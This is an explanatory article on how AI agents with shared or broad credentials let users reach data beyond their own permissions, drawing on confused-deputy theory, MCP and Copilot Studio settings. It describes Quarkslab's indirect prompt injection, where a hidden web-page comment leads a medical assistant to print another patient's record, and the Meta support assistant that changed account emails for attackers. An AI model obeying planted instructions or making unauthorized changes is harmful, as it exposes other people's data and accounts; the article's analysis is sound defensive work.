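# What users can learn through AI agents that hold access to systems and credentials

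## How does access control work for people, and what is a tool-using agent?

An AI agent is a language model that takes instructions in ordinary language and can call outside software to read data or take actions. Companies connect agents to databases, mailboxes and cloud systems so that employees can ask questions and get answers drawn from company records. Someone has to give the agent a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the holder may use it. The requesting user (the person whose message the agent is answering) often has no such credential and may have no right to the records. How much that person can learn by asking the agent is a question of access control, the part of computer security that governs who may read or change what. Engineers developed most of its rules for people with their own accounts.

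Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In it, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of information, and denial of use. They added that the biggest complication on a shared computer is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. An employee who asks the office assistant what a colleague earns fits that description, since he has an account and logged in properly.

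### An employee opens a salary file

Ruth works in payroll and needs the salary file, so she types her name and password. The system runs the password through a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, then compares the result with a stored copy. A thief who steals the stored copies must still work out the passwords. This step, called authentication, verifies the identity of whoever is making a request. The system then attaches a label to everything Ruth's programs do, and her programs cannot forge or change it. The label identifies a principal, which is a person, organisation or program whose authority the system recognises. For Saltzer and Schroeder, the principal is also the unit of accountability, so anyone who later needs to know who opened the file can check the label.

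When Ruth asks for the file, software reads the label on her request and looks for it on the file's access control list, which names the principals who may open it. Ruth is on the list, so the file opens. Her colleague Tom, from sales, also logs in successfully, but he is not on the list and is refused. Deciding whether a principal may do a particular thing to a particular object is called authorization. People often confuse it with authentication, and the confusion does more harm with agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), points out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out for a given human or task.

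Most companies define roles, such as "payroll clerk", and list permissions for each role rather than for each person. They then assign the roles to people. When Ruth moves to marketing, an administrator takes the payroll role away from her, and she loses access to the salary file and everything else the role allowed.

Programs need accounts too. The job that computes everyone's pay on the last night of the month reads the salary file with nobody at a keyboard. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own permissions. The log records these reads under the job's name, which is correct because no person asked for them.

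Other programs should act for one person. Suppose Ruth uses a tax application that needs her payslips. She could give it her password, but then it could do anything she can. Usually, the application instead sends her to her employer's login page, where she agrees to let it read her payslips. OAuth is the common standard for this. The login system then issues a delegated token, a credential that lets a program act for one user within stated limits. When the application presents the token to the payslip system, the token identifies the request as made on Ruth's behalf and limited to payslips.

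A guard can check names against a list, or it can accept any valid ticket, as a lock accepts any matching key. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that most real systems do both: the guard looks for a person's name on a list and issues temporary tickets, which the lower levels of the system then accept. Tickets are quick to check, but the check doesn't show how the holder got the ticket, which makes it harder to trace an action back to a person.

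The same paper sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege is the rule that each program and each user gets only the permissions that the job needs. It limits the damage from both accidents and malice, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation is the rule that the system checks every access to every object when it happens, and does not readily rely on remembered results of earlier checks. The paper concludes from this second rule that the system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. If the system misidentifies the source, the check gives the wrong answer even though it runs as designed.

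A lesser-known principle on their list also applies to the office assistant. They advised designers to minimise any mechanism that many users share, because every shared mechanism could carry information from one user to another. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as laws, and that a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully.

All these checks apply when information is released. Once Ruth has opened the file, nothing described so far stops her from reading it aloud in the canteen. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control after release as a separate, harder problem, which they called "putting strings on information". In 1975 they found that systems attempting it were rare and incomplete.

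### Hardy's compiler

Login-based access control assumes that each request carries one person's authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the system designer Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about a program that broke this assumption. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the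 operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

The obvious repairs work badly. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the name SYSX did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the licence.

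Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions, because the customer had started it, and it had its own licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use for each. This is why it is called a confused deputy, which is a privileged program that somebody leads into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority. Neither party has to do anything that looks like an attack, and in this case the customer supplied a file name in a place meant for file names.

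The kind of permission that makes this possible is now called ambient authority. A program relies on ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on the program's identity, regardless of who asked the program to act. Tymshare first tried a patch, adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating whose authority it was using. The compiler's request to open the billing file would have failed under the customer's authority. But some applications needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides file access.

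Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. Because each capability includes its own permission, the compiler would never have to work out whose permission applies.

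Hardy had a stake in the argument, since he was helping to build KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. He left the proof that access lists cannot solve the problem as an exercise for the reader. His description of the problem has held up, but capabilities have not spread widely, and mainstream operating systems still run largely on ambient authority. When a program serves several people at once, the common fix is some version of having it switch to the authority of the person it is acting for, which works only if the programmer remembers to include the switch every time.

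His compiler destroyed the billing file by overwriting it, and somebody noticed. Misusing a deputy to read a file leaves less evidence. If a customer had used the compiler to print the billing file instead, the file would have been intact the next morning.

### The same salary question, asked through an agent

Suppose Tom from sales asks the company's assistant what the head of marketing earns. He has already logged in, so the application that runs the conversation has authenticated him and stored his name.

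The application sends the model text containing the company's instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is outside software that the model can request to use, such as a search of the personnel database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now a common way to connect models to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard for linking data sources and AI tools. MCP's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put monthly downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion.

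The model can only write text, so it cannot open a database itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software then executes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup whose parameters are the name of the tool and one argument, the city of New York. Tom's question would produce a similar call, with a personnel search as the tool and "head of marketing" as the argument. The model selects the tool and fills in the argument based on the conversation, a design the specification calls "model-controlled".

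Those parameters don't identify the person who made the request. Each MCP request must also carry metadata, which in the July 2026 revision gives the protocol version, the client software's name and version, and the features it supports. The release post's term "client identity" refers to the application, so this metadata doesn't identify Tom either.

Tom's identity can therefore reach the database only with the credential, which software outside the model attaches. The application might hold a delegated token for Tom, obtained when he logged in. The database would then check Tom's permissions, find that he may not read salaries, and refuse the request, as it would if he had queried it directly. Or the software might attach the credential of a service account set up for the assistant, and the requesting user's identity can be lost at this step. The database authenticates the service account,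 finds it on the access control list and returns the salary. It has checked the access, as complete mediation requires, but it has confirmed only that the assistant may read salaries, without checking whether Tom may.

The application adds the returned row to the model's input, and the model writes Tom an answer. The agent's excess access is everything the service account can read that Tom cannot. In this setup, that data stays hidden from Tom only if the model leaves it out of its reply.

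MCP allows this outcome but does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional. If a server (the program that wraps the database and offers it as a tool) runs on the same machine as the application, it should take its credentials from its environment. In practice, these are settings that somebody entered at installation. The project's guidance for developers strongly recommends authorization where a server reads user-specific data or where the company needs to audit who did what. A personnel database meets both conditions.

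*MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) describes how users were meant to configure the official servers for three well-known products. Grafana's server, for monitoring dashboards, took a service account token. GitHub's, for source code, took a personal access token, and Stripe's, for payments, took a secret key. This is a small sample from a personal blog. The arrangement is harmless when a developer runs the GitHub server alone on her laptop with her own token, because the agent then has the same authority as its user. But if forty colleagues share an assistant that uses that server, all their requests reach GitHub as hers.

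The user's identity can also be lost one step later. Suppose the application does send a token for Tom, and the MCP server accepts it. The server still has to log in to the database behind it, but Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to accept only tokens issued for their own use and forbids them from passing those tokens on. The ban makes sense because it limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it means the server needs a second credential for the database. Writing about the June 2025 revision, peteski22 argues that the protocol pushed developers towards a single fixed key because it didn't say how to get that second credential.

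By design, the server has little context from which to work out that Tom is the one asking. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, the application Tom is typing into, and that each server receives only the information it needs. This protects Tom's conversation from every outside service the assistant uses, but it also leaves the system that holds the salaries with no independent evidence of who wants them.

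The specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications should show the user what a call will send before it is sent. Those safeguards protect a user from an agent that misbehaves, but here the user is Tom, who would willingly approve the call.

This closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler. The argument in a tool call is a name, the permission comes from a credential that somebody configured separately, and the call has no parameter for stating whose authority it uses. MCP's designers recognize the hazard in at least one part of the protocol. When a server issues an identifier for the model to carry from call to call, such as a shopping basket number, their guidance is that the identifier is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization every time. With a shared service account, however,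 the caller is the assistant, so the check passes for every user.

An agent differs from the compiler, mostly in ways that make it harder to secure. The compiler accepted one file name, and an engineer could list the places in its code that opened files. An agent decides which tool to call, and with what arguments, based on free text, some of which may come from outsiders who have planted instructions in it. Surapani and colleagues note that the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested it, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may be four separate entities. In some deployments, the first agent also hands parts of the job to other agents, and Tom's name can be lost at each hand-over.

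Saltzer and Schroeder proposed protected subsystems for cases in which a list of permitted users is too coarse. In one of their examples, a company might want to let people see only salaries under $15,000, or only the average salary. A protected subsystem encloses the data in a program that has sole access to it and that other programs can call only at specified entry points. An agent running on a service account is in much the same position, between users and a file they cannot open themselves. But its entry point is a text box that accepts any sentence, and unless someone has built a check outside the model, the rule about who may see which salary exists only in the agent's instructions.

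## Whose permissions does the agent use when it answers?

What Tom can learn about the head of marketing's salary depends on whose credential the software attaches to the tool call. The credential may belong to Tom, the colleague who built the assistant, a service account, or the assistant itself.

### The condition for a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the problem with a graph of permissions. Every person, program, file and database is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. Tom has an arrow to his own calendar and none to Ruth's. The agent is a point too, with arrows of its own. Call the set of all arrows R. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses some target for an authenticated user, and

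(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user asks for something they aren't allowed to access, and the agent, which is allowed to access it, serves the request. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent provides them because it has access to the personnel database for administrative work.

As with Hardy's compiler, this condition does not depend on the user's intentions or wording. By contrast, Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, depends on which text the model treated as an instruction, where that text came from, and whether the resulting action served the user's task. They assign these questions to idealised "oracle functions", which real defences can only approximate because engineers must infer the answers from a neural network's behaviour. Ordinary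 software can detect a confused deputy using the user's name, the target's name and two look-ups in a permission table, but it lacks the user's name when many people share one account.

Siu and colleagues classify the attack as a violation of source authorization, their rule that an agent should execute only instructions from authorized sources. But their formula for that rule tests whether the source is authenticated, and Tom has logged in, so his request passes. The request fails a different rule, data isolation, which allows information into a tool call only if its source has an arrow to the destination. The search term came from Tom, who has no arrow to the personnel database. However, the model wrote the tool call, and if the software records the agent as the source of the search term, the request passes this rule too. These problems with classification don't weaken the condition for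 a confused deputy, which is clear enough by itself.

### Excess access

The condition concerns one request for one target. Applied to everything the agent can read, it gives a measure of how much a user could obtain. Write R(agent) for the set of resources that the agent can read and R(user) for the set that the requesting user can read. The excess access is the difference between them:

excess access = R(agent) − R(user)

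Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, of which Tom may read 200 and the agent 900. If the agent can read all of Tom's documents, the excess access is 900 − 200 = 700 documents. The agent might lack some of Tom's, such as drafts in his private folder, but it can lack at most 100, so the excess access can't be more than 800. Siu and colleagues' condition would hold for those 700 to 800 documents if Tom asked and the agent complied.

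If the agent instead answers Tom with a token that carries only Tom's rights, R(agent) shrinks to his 200 documents, or to fewer if the token covers only his sales folder. Subtracting R(user) leaves nothing, so the excess access is zero. However Tom words his question, the agent can't fetch a document that he couldn't have opened himself. But the agent can no longer draw on the other documents, and somebody may have built it specifically so that salespeople could get answers from them.

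Excess access depends on both the agent and the user. If a subcontractor may read only 10 of the 900 documents the agent can read, the excess is 890. For an auditor who may read all 1,000 documents, the excess is zero. A company can therefore increase the exposure by sharing the agent with more people, even if it changes no permissions. If the agent accepts visitors who haven't logged in, R(user) contains no internal documents for them, so the excess is all 900.

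The count is crude because it gives a canteen menu the same weight as a salary file. It also measures what a person could obtain if the agent always complied, but models sometimes refuse, and only experiments can establish how reliably they do.

### Four arrangements

The credential decides the size of R(agent), and in practice there are four common choices.

| Credential | What the agent can read | Excess access | What makes it grow |
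|---|---|---|---|
| User's delegated token | What the user can read, or less | None | Nothing, while each user has a separate token |
| Maker credentials | What the maker can read through the connected tools | The maker's access minus the user's | New duties for the maker, new users for the agent |
| Service account | What an administrator has granted | The account's access minus the user's | New grants, new users |
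| Agent's own identity | What people have shared with it | The shared material minus the user's access | Every file, channel or email thread that someone adds |

Microsoft calls the delegated arrangement "on-behalf-of" access in its documentation for Agent 365, a service that adds agents to its office software. In a Teams chat, an agent with this access can see and do only what its user can, and the user has to consent to it. This arrangement suits an assistant that answers questions, but it works less well for a nightly job because nobody is there to sign in.

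With maker credentials, what users can reach through an agent can change whenever its maker's own access changes. Suppose a finance manager builds an agent that answers questions about travel expenses, and connects it to the company's file store with her own account. A year later she joins the committee planning redundancies. If the connection lets the agent search everything she can open, her colleagues can now reach the committee's papers through the agent, even though nobody has edited it.

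A service account avoids the dependence on one person, and an administrator has to approve its permissions. But to give every user complete answers, the account must be able to read whatever any of them may read. Each user can then reach, through the agent, documents that only colleagues are allowed to open. The more staff differ in what they may read, the larger this excess access becomes. In *Using Service Accounts To Build Copilot Agents*, Ncube (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether to use such an account for an agent that employees would each use individually. A Microsoft moderator advised against it and recommended user-delegated access, because service accounts can bypass individual permissions and make actions hard to trace. A forum answer isn't formal policy, but the reasoning is sound.

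In Agent 365, an agent can have its own identity, which lets it have an email address, join groups and log in as itself. It gains access to more material as people include it in their work. Adding it to a Teams channel gives it the existing and future posts, the files and the meeting transcripts, and copying it into an email gives it the whole thread. Microsoft warns that the agent may include this material in its answers to people who have no access to the original, regardless of the original's sensitivity labels or permissions. Someone who shares a file with the agent for one task cannot know who will question it later.

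A separate identity can also simply help administrators supervise an agent. Microsoft is previewing a feature that gives each new agent built in Copilot Studio an entry in the company's directory, and it plans to make these entries compulsory for new agents. Administrators can then see which outside services an agent may call and set conditions on them. However, an agent with its own entry can still fetch data with somebody else's credentials.

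### Copilot Studio and the maker's credentials

Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls the person who builds one the maker. When the maker adds a tool that connects to another system, the tool needs a credential, which can be either the maker's or the end user's.

People have ordinary reasons to choose the maker's credentials. Duffy (2026) explained on Microsoft's forum that he wanted colleagues to get answers that drew on ServiceNow, a system for tracking IT requests, and he thought his own read-only access was enough. He found the option for maker-provided credentials in the tool's settings, and the agent worked. Duffy created excess access on purpose, much as an employee might copy figures from a restricted system into a newsletter. Whether that is acceptable depends on what his account can read and who can talk to the agent.

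Microsoft's guidance recommends using the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as looking up the support team's phone number for a postal code, and the user's own credentials where access must be restricted to particular people. It also lists places where users cannot sign in to a tool, including mobile apps and the demonstration website. A maker who wants the agent to work there has an incentive to supply a credential instead.

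Security researchers have reported that Copilot Studio's default settings lead makers to the wrong choice of credentials. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, says in *Inside Copilot Studio* that maker credentials are "often" the default when somebody sets up a tool. In an interview for TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart said that the product defaults to the creator's credentials, without the qualifier "often".

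Microsoft's own account is different, though not entirely consistent. In a February 2026 post on misconfigured agents, Microsoft (2026) states that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default and warns makers who switch to their own. But the same post says that makers sometimes leave their own credentials in place because these are "the default setting of certain tools", which it doesn't name. Duffy had to go looking for the maker option a month earlier, which fits an end-user default. End-user credentials are probably the general default, with exceptions for some tools, so BeyondTrust's unqualified claim is too strong.

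A second default governs which credentials makers can choose. An administrator can forbid maker credentials for a whole environment, the unit in which a company groups its agents. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, both kinds of credential are permitted unless somebody changes the setting. So if a company changes neither default, most of its tools start out safe, but makers are free to change them.

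The administrator block's general availability has been delayed. In Microsoft customer notices reposted by the IT company itelio, one gave the date as 30 October 2025 and a later one gave 25 August 2026. Microsoft's release plan lists the public preview for September 2025 and notes that delivery dates may change. According to both the plan and the notices, the block is off until an administrator turns it on.

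Turning on the block immediately switches every tool of every agent in the environment to end-user credentials, and people who start a new conversation have to sign in to the connected service. If a user lacks permission for something, the agent can't do it for them. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because no user is present to sign in. For that reason, a company may leave the block off in environments where it runs such agents, although Microsoft recommends the block for sensitive and production environments.

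Microsoft has also been working on a less drastic control. Its list of planned features includes a check for "credential oversharing", with a preview in July 2026 and general availability in September. According to a Microsoft release note, the system can enforce a company's rules on shared maker connections when somebody shares, publishes or runs an agent. The rules can therefore apply when excess access first appears, since an agent that runs on its maker's credentials gives nobody extra access until the maker shares it with a less privileged colleague.

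Some agent settings are riskier in combination. In its February post, Microsoft imagines a help desk agent that a member of the support team connects to an internal customer database. He decides that the agent needs no authentication because only employees will use it, but now anyone with the link can question it. If the database connection also uses his credentials, a stranger can read everything he can read through it. The agent could also keep running after he leaves the company, another risk the post warns about.

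### A rule in the system prompt is not a permission check

Developers who give an agent broad access often write a rule in its system prompt, the instructions the application sends to the model before the conversation. The rule might be that the agent must only discuss the user's own records. The French security company Quarkslab built a small medical application to show why such a rule doesn't restrict access.

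In the demonstration, a patient named John Doe, whose patient number is 1, logs in and talks to an assistant. The assistant has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's medical history. The tool accepts any number because its code never checks whether the number belongs to the person who logged in. In the first test, the system prompt contained no restriction, and John got another patient's history by asking for it by number.

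Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it could access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed, and a developer testing the application might well have concluded that the problem was fixed.

But the tool was unchanged and could still fetch every other patient's record as well as John's. The testers next gave the assistant a web page supposedly about a diabetes study. A hidden comment in the page stated that the analysis required another patient's history. The model called the tool with that patient's number and printed the record. Only the text that prompted the model to call the tool differed from the first test. The application used the same authority to fetch the record, which again passed from the database through the tool and the model to John.

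The repair was a few lines of code in the tool. The new version takes the user's identity from the login session, which the model cannot alter, and refuses the request if the requested patient number doesn't match. Quarkslab also offers a shorter version in which the tool takes no patient number as an argument and always returns the logged-in user's record. When the testers restored the first, unrestricted system prompt and repeated the attack with the web page, the tool refused the request.

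This also shows that R(agent) should be measured by what the agent can obtain through its tools. After the repair, the application's database connection could still read every patient's record, but the tool kept the agent from obtaining them for John. A powerful account behind a tool therefore need not give the agent any excess access, provided that the tool checks each call against the requesting user's permissions, a method known as per-call authorization.

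The demonstration is weak evidence of how easily models give in to such attacks. Quarkslab wrote the application for the purpose, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and reported single successes and failures without rates. A current model might well ignore the hidden comment. The demonstration is more useful as a comparison of the two repairs. The sentence in the system prompt changed how the model responded to one phrasing, and a better model would presumably resist more phrasings. With the check in the tool, John's access to the record no longer depended on how the model responded.

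The sentence did some good, since it stopped the direct request and most patients would never try anything else. Quarkslab agrees that a robust system prompt is important. Such an instruction might be enough for an agent whose excess access is limited to slightly embarrassing documents. With medical records, it leaves each patient's privacy dependent on the model's judgement in every conversation with every other patient.

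### Two deployed assistants

Sage Copilot is an assistant from Sage, a British company that sells accounting software to small businesses. In January 2025 The Register reported that a customer had asked the assistant for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. Sage acknowledged that the assistant had shown unrelated business information to a small number of customers, but denied that it had exposed any invoices.

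Both versions say that some data crossed between customers' accounts, though they disagree about what kind. That data was clearly forbidden, because one business has no right to another's accounts and no customer could have granted that right through a careless setting. The assistant must have had some route to data outside the account of the customer who was asking. The customer seems to have made a routine request, and it is not known why that data came back. The software may have relied on the model to supply the right customer number, as in Quarkslab's application. Or an ordinary programming error may have mixed up two customers' sessions, in which case a web page with buttons could have leaked the same data. Sage's denial doesn't settle which of these happened.

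The other case began with an action. At the end of May 2026, according to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions circulated on the messaging service Telegram for taking over Instagram accounts through the support assistant of Instagram's owner, Meta. In a video the attackers released, an attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the target's home town, started a password reset, and chose to chat with the assistant. He asked it to link the account to a new email address, and it sent a one-time code there. The code proved only that he could read his own email, but it let him reset the account's password. People using the method briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

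In a filing, Meta said 20,225 people were affected and attributed the takeovers to a bug in a separate code path. By that account, the fault was in ordinary software, not the model's judgement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the design, writing in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot able to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process", and that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. The two explanations are compatible, since a bug may have removed the check that should have stopped the change of address, and the assistant's design then allowed a polite request to exploit its absence.

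The attacker had no permission to change the account's email address, but the assistant could get it changed. That matches Siu and colleagues' condition, except that theirs assumes an authenticated user and this attacker hadn't logged in as anyone. A person who is locked out of an account has no login session and so no token to delegate, which rules out the safest of the four arrangements. Any recovery system, with or without a language model, therefore has to act under its own authority, and its security depends on how it establishes that the person asking owns the account. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If so, that check worked, and the assistant could not waive it. This is the attackers' own claim, though Krebs on Security also thought that even a code sent by text message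 would probably have blocked the attack.

The assistant made an unauthorized change for the attacker but disclosed nothing in the conversation itself. The disclosure came afterwards, because whoever resets the password can log in as the owner and read the account's private messages, its restricted posts and the contact details in its settings. In the terms used above, one action moved all of the owner's data into R(user). A company that calculates excess access only from what its agent can read would miss this, since an agent that can't read any messages may still be able to hand over the account that contains them.

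### How common are these failures?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common this is. Microsoft writes that it repeatedly sees small configuration choices turn into security gaps, and that agents like its help desk example may be more common than readers expect. It gives no number of agents, companies or incidents. In the TechNadu interview, Maxwell-Stewart claimed that "most organizations" give Copilot Studio agents broader permissions than they realise, and that the same gaps appear almost everywhere. He didn't describe a sample or a method of counting.

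Both companies have seen more real deployments than an outsider can, so their impressions are some evidence that the problem exists, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs. BeyondTrust sells privileged-access controls, and Microsoft's post directs readers to its own security products. Companies that ask for a security review may also differ from those that don't. Maxwell-Stewart attributes the widespread gaps partly to maker credentials being the standard setting, which conflicts with Microsoft's description of the product.

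Even a careful survey of agents' permission settings would not measure how often they leak data. An agent that runs on its maker's credentials exposes nothing extra if all its users have the same rights as the maker, and an agent with far more access than its users may never get a question that draws on that access. Incidents are also hard to count because they can go unnoticed or unreported. The Instagram takeovers became public because the attackers defaced well-known accounts and released a video, and the Sage case became public because a customer noticed data that was not his. An employee who learns a colleague's salary from the office assistant has little reason to report it, and if the agent used a shared account, the database log records an authorized read.

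Any Microsoft customer with the right security product can count how many of its agents use these settings. With its February post, Microsoft released search queries that list a company's published agents with maker credentials, its agents without authentication, and its agents shared with the whole organisation. Totals from many customers, combined with data on how many people can use each agent and what those people are allowed to read, would make it possible to estimate how much access agents give people beyond their own permissions. For now there are only impressions.

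## What changes even when the agent has exactly the user's permissions?

Suppose a company's agent sends every request with the delegated token of the employee who made it, so the agent has no access beyond that employee's. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, works broadly like this. It searches the mail, chats and documents that its user is allowed to open, and writes an answer from what it finds.

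Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, calls Copilot a "clone" of the user in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (roughly "Copilot through privacy glasses", 2024), a report from a joint project with the university NTNU. Copilot gives the user no new permissions, but asking it a question differs from opening the files directly, and some of the differences affect who learns what.

### Files that were open but hard to find

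In June 2024 the newspaper Khrono reported that the University of Oslo had left job applicants' CVs, and the hiring committees' assessments of them, open to every employee. In its notice to Datatilsynet, the university pointed out that an employee would have had to search for the files or come across them by chance, which made it less likely that anyone unauthorized had seen them.

Datatilsynet accepts that this argument usually carries some weight in deciding whether a breach affected anyone. It carries less weight when an organisation uses Copilot, because Copilot easily retrieves material from obscure places, including some the user didn't know she could open.

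To open a misplaced file, a person needs some idea that it exists and a reason to look for it. With Copilot, she only needs to ask a question on a related subject. The software searches everything she is allowed to open and passes the matching text to the model, which uses it in the answer. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who innocently asks about the company's structure and gets details of a confidential reorganisation, all from files she was allowed to open. The difficulty of finding those details had protected them, although no permission table recorded that protection.

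Microsoft calls oversharing, or giving more people access than the owner intended, one of the most common risks in Copilot deployments. The security company Varonis (2025) examined 1,000 organisations for its *2025 State of Data Security Report*. In 90% of them, all employees could reach sensitive files through Copilot, and the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff. Another security company, Concentric AI, reported in its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* that 57% of the records its customers had shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information, based on data from January to June 2025.

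Both companies sell software that finds and closes this kind of exposure. Concentric AI also dropped all values below 1,000, assuming the customer had already dealt with the problem, and this raises its average counts. Datatilsynet, which doesn't sell such software, also says that in its experience organisations very commonly store personal data where the wrong people can open it. The exposure is probably widespread, even if the exact percentages are somewhat doubtful.

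These figures count what employees could reach, which may be far more than they saw. Varonis imagines an insurance company whose 2,000 employees each enter 20 prompts a day, and calculates 200,000 chances a week for sensitive data to be exposed. That counts every prompt as a chance, including a request to shorten an email. Concentric AI reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in six months, and that customers averaged a little over 3,000 interactions with it. If both numbers describe the same activity, Copilot accessed about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. That is more than anyone would read in one answer, so "accessed" probably includes everything the search looked at. How often employees learned something they shouldn't have is still unknown.

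### Are these just old permission errors?

A defender of Copilot can reply that none of these errors is new. A year before Microsoft launched Copilot for its office software in November 2023, Concentric AI counted an average of 802,000 overshared files per organisation, including 160,000 that staff had shared with everyone in the company. (Some sources, including *It only sees your slice*, a guide to workplace assistants, still present the 802,000 figure as a 2026 finding.) Microsoft says that oversharing can occur in Copilot "just as it would with everyday search". The University of Oslo's files would have been open to all staff with or without an agent.

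On this view, the agent even helps the company by exposing mistakes that administrators can then correct. Something similar happened at NTNU. After a pilot, the university decided it was not ready to introduce Copilot for everyone, partly because its own information wasn't in good enough order.

The argument is right about the cause, and correcting the permissions is the proper remedy. It is less convincing about the harm, which depends on how many people can open a file and how likely each is to find it. Suppose a permission error lets 5,000 employees open a list of planned redundancies. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a year, the expected number of readers is 0.5. If ordinary questions to an assistant raise that chance to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 50, even though the permissions are the same.

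Two Microsoft settings for administrators suggest that how easily people can find a file matters separately from whether they have permission to open it. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a fixed list of people, overriding its existing permissions. Restricted Content Discovery keeps an overshared site out of Copilot and limits users' ability to search it. Microsoft recommends the second for cases that need immediate action. Restricting discovery would be of little use if an overshared file were equally dangerous whether or not people could find it.

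Correcting the permissions can also take a long time. Only 34% of organisations know where all their data is, according to a survey by the security company Thales reported in *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company can't fix the sharing settings of files it hasn't located, and its employees can ask the assistant questions in the meantime.

So the counter-argument is right about how files come to be overshared, but only partly right about the effect. It doesn't apply to information that gets out when every permission is set as the company intended.

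### Two permitted totals reveal one salary

Suppose Tom now manages his team's budget. The company lets him see the team's total payroll, but not what each person earns. In May the annual payroll for five members is 450,000. Anna leaves, and in June the payroll for the remaining four is 360,000.

450,000 − 360,000 = 90,000

If nobody else's pay changed, Anna earned 90,000. The payroll system checked Tom's permission twice and was right to let him through both times.

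Releasing only averages, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem, doesn't help. Here the average is 90,000 before Anna leaves and 90,000 afterwards, so nothing seems to have changed. But Tom knows the size of his team. If *n* people earn *a* on average, and after one departure the remaining *n* − 1 earn *b* on average, then the person who left earned

*na* − (*n* − 1)*b*

which in this case is 5 × 90,000 − 4 × 90,000 = 90,000.

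Tom can't tell from the two totals alone whether the subtraction gives the right answer. If two people leave in the same month, he learns only what they earned together. If the four who stayed received raises totaling 8,000, his figure is too low, and Anna earned 98,000.

Tom could always have worked this out by hand from two printed reports. An agent can collect the totals, the size of the team and the date of Anna's departure from several systems at once, and it may do the subtraction without being told to. If Tom asks why payroll costs fell in June, a helpful agent might answer that Anna left and that her salary was 90,000, even though Tom never asked for her salary and the agent never read it in any record.

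In its summary of NTNU's Copilot pilot, DataEthics.eu warns that everything a person gives Copilot access to can be "used and combined in completely new ways". Datatilsynet adds that a task requiring no personal data may end up involving some, because Copilot draws on everything its user can open and can link that information. Both are warnings about what could happen and don't show how often it has.

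The usual check can't catch this, because it examines one access at a time and the leak comes from the pair. A control would have to take earlier answers into account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes one system that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, and another that keeps a record of disclosures across tasks. Somebody has to foresee a combination and write a rule to block it. Even a good rule fails if Tom gets the June total from the agent and finds the May total in an old budget presentation.

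### An answer in a shared channel

A delegated token identifies who made a request, not who will read the answer. In a private chat, only the person who asked reads it, but many companies also put agents in group channels, where other people may read it too.

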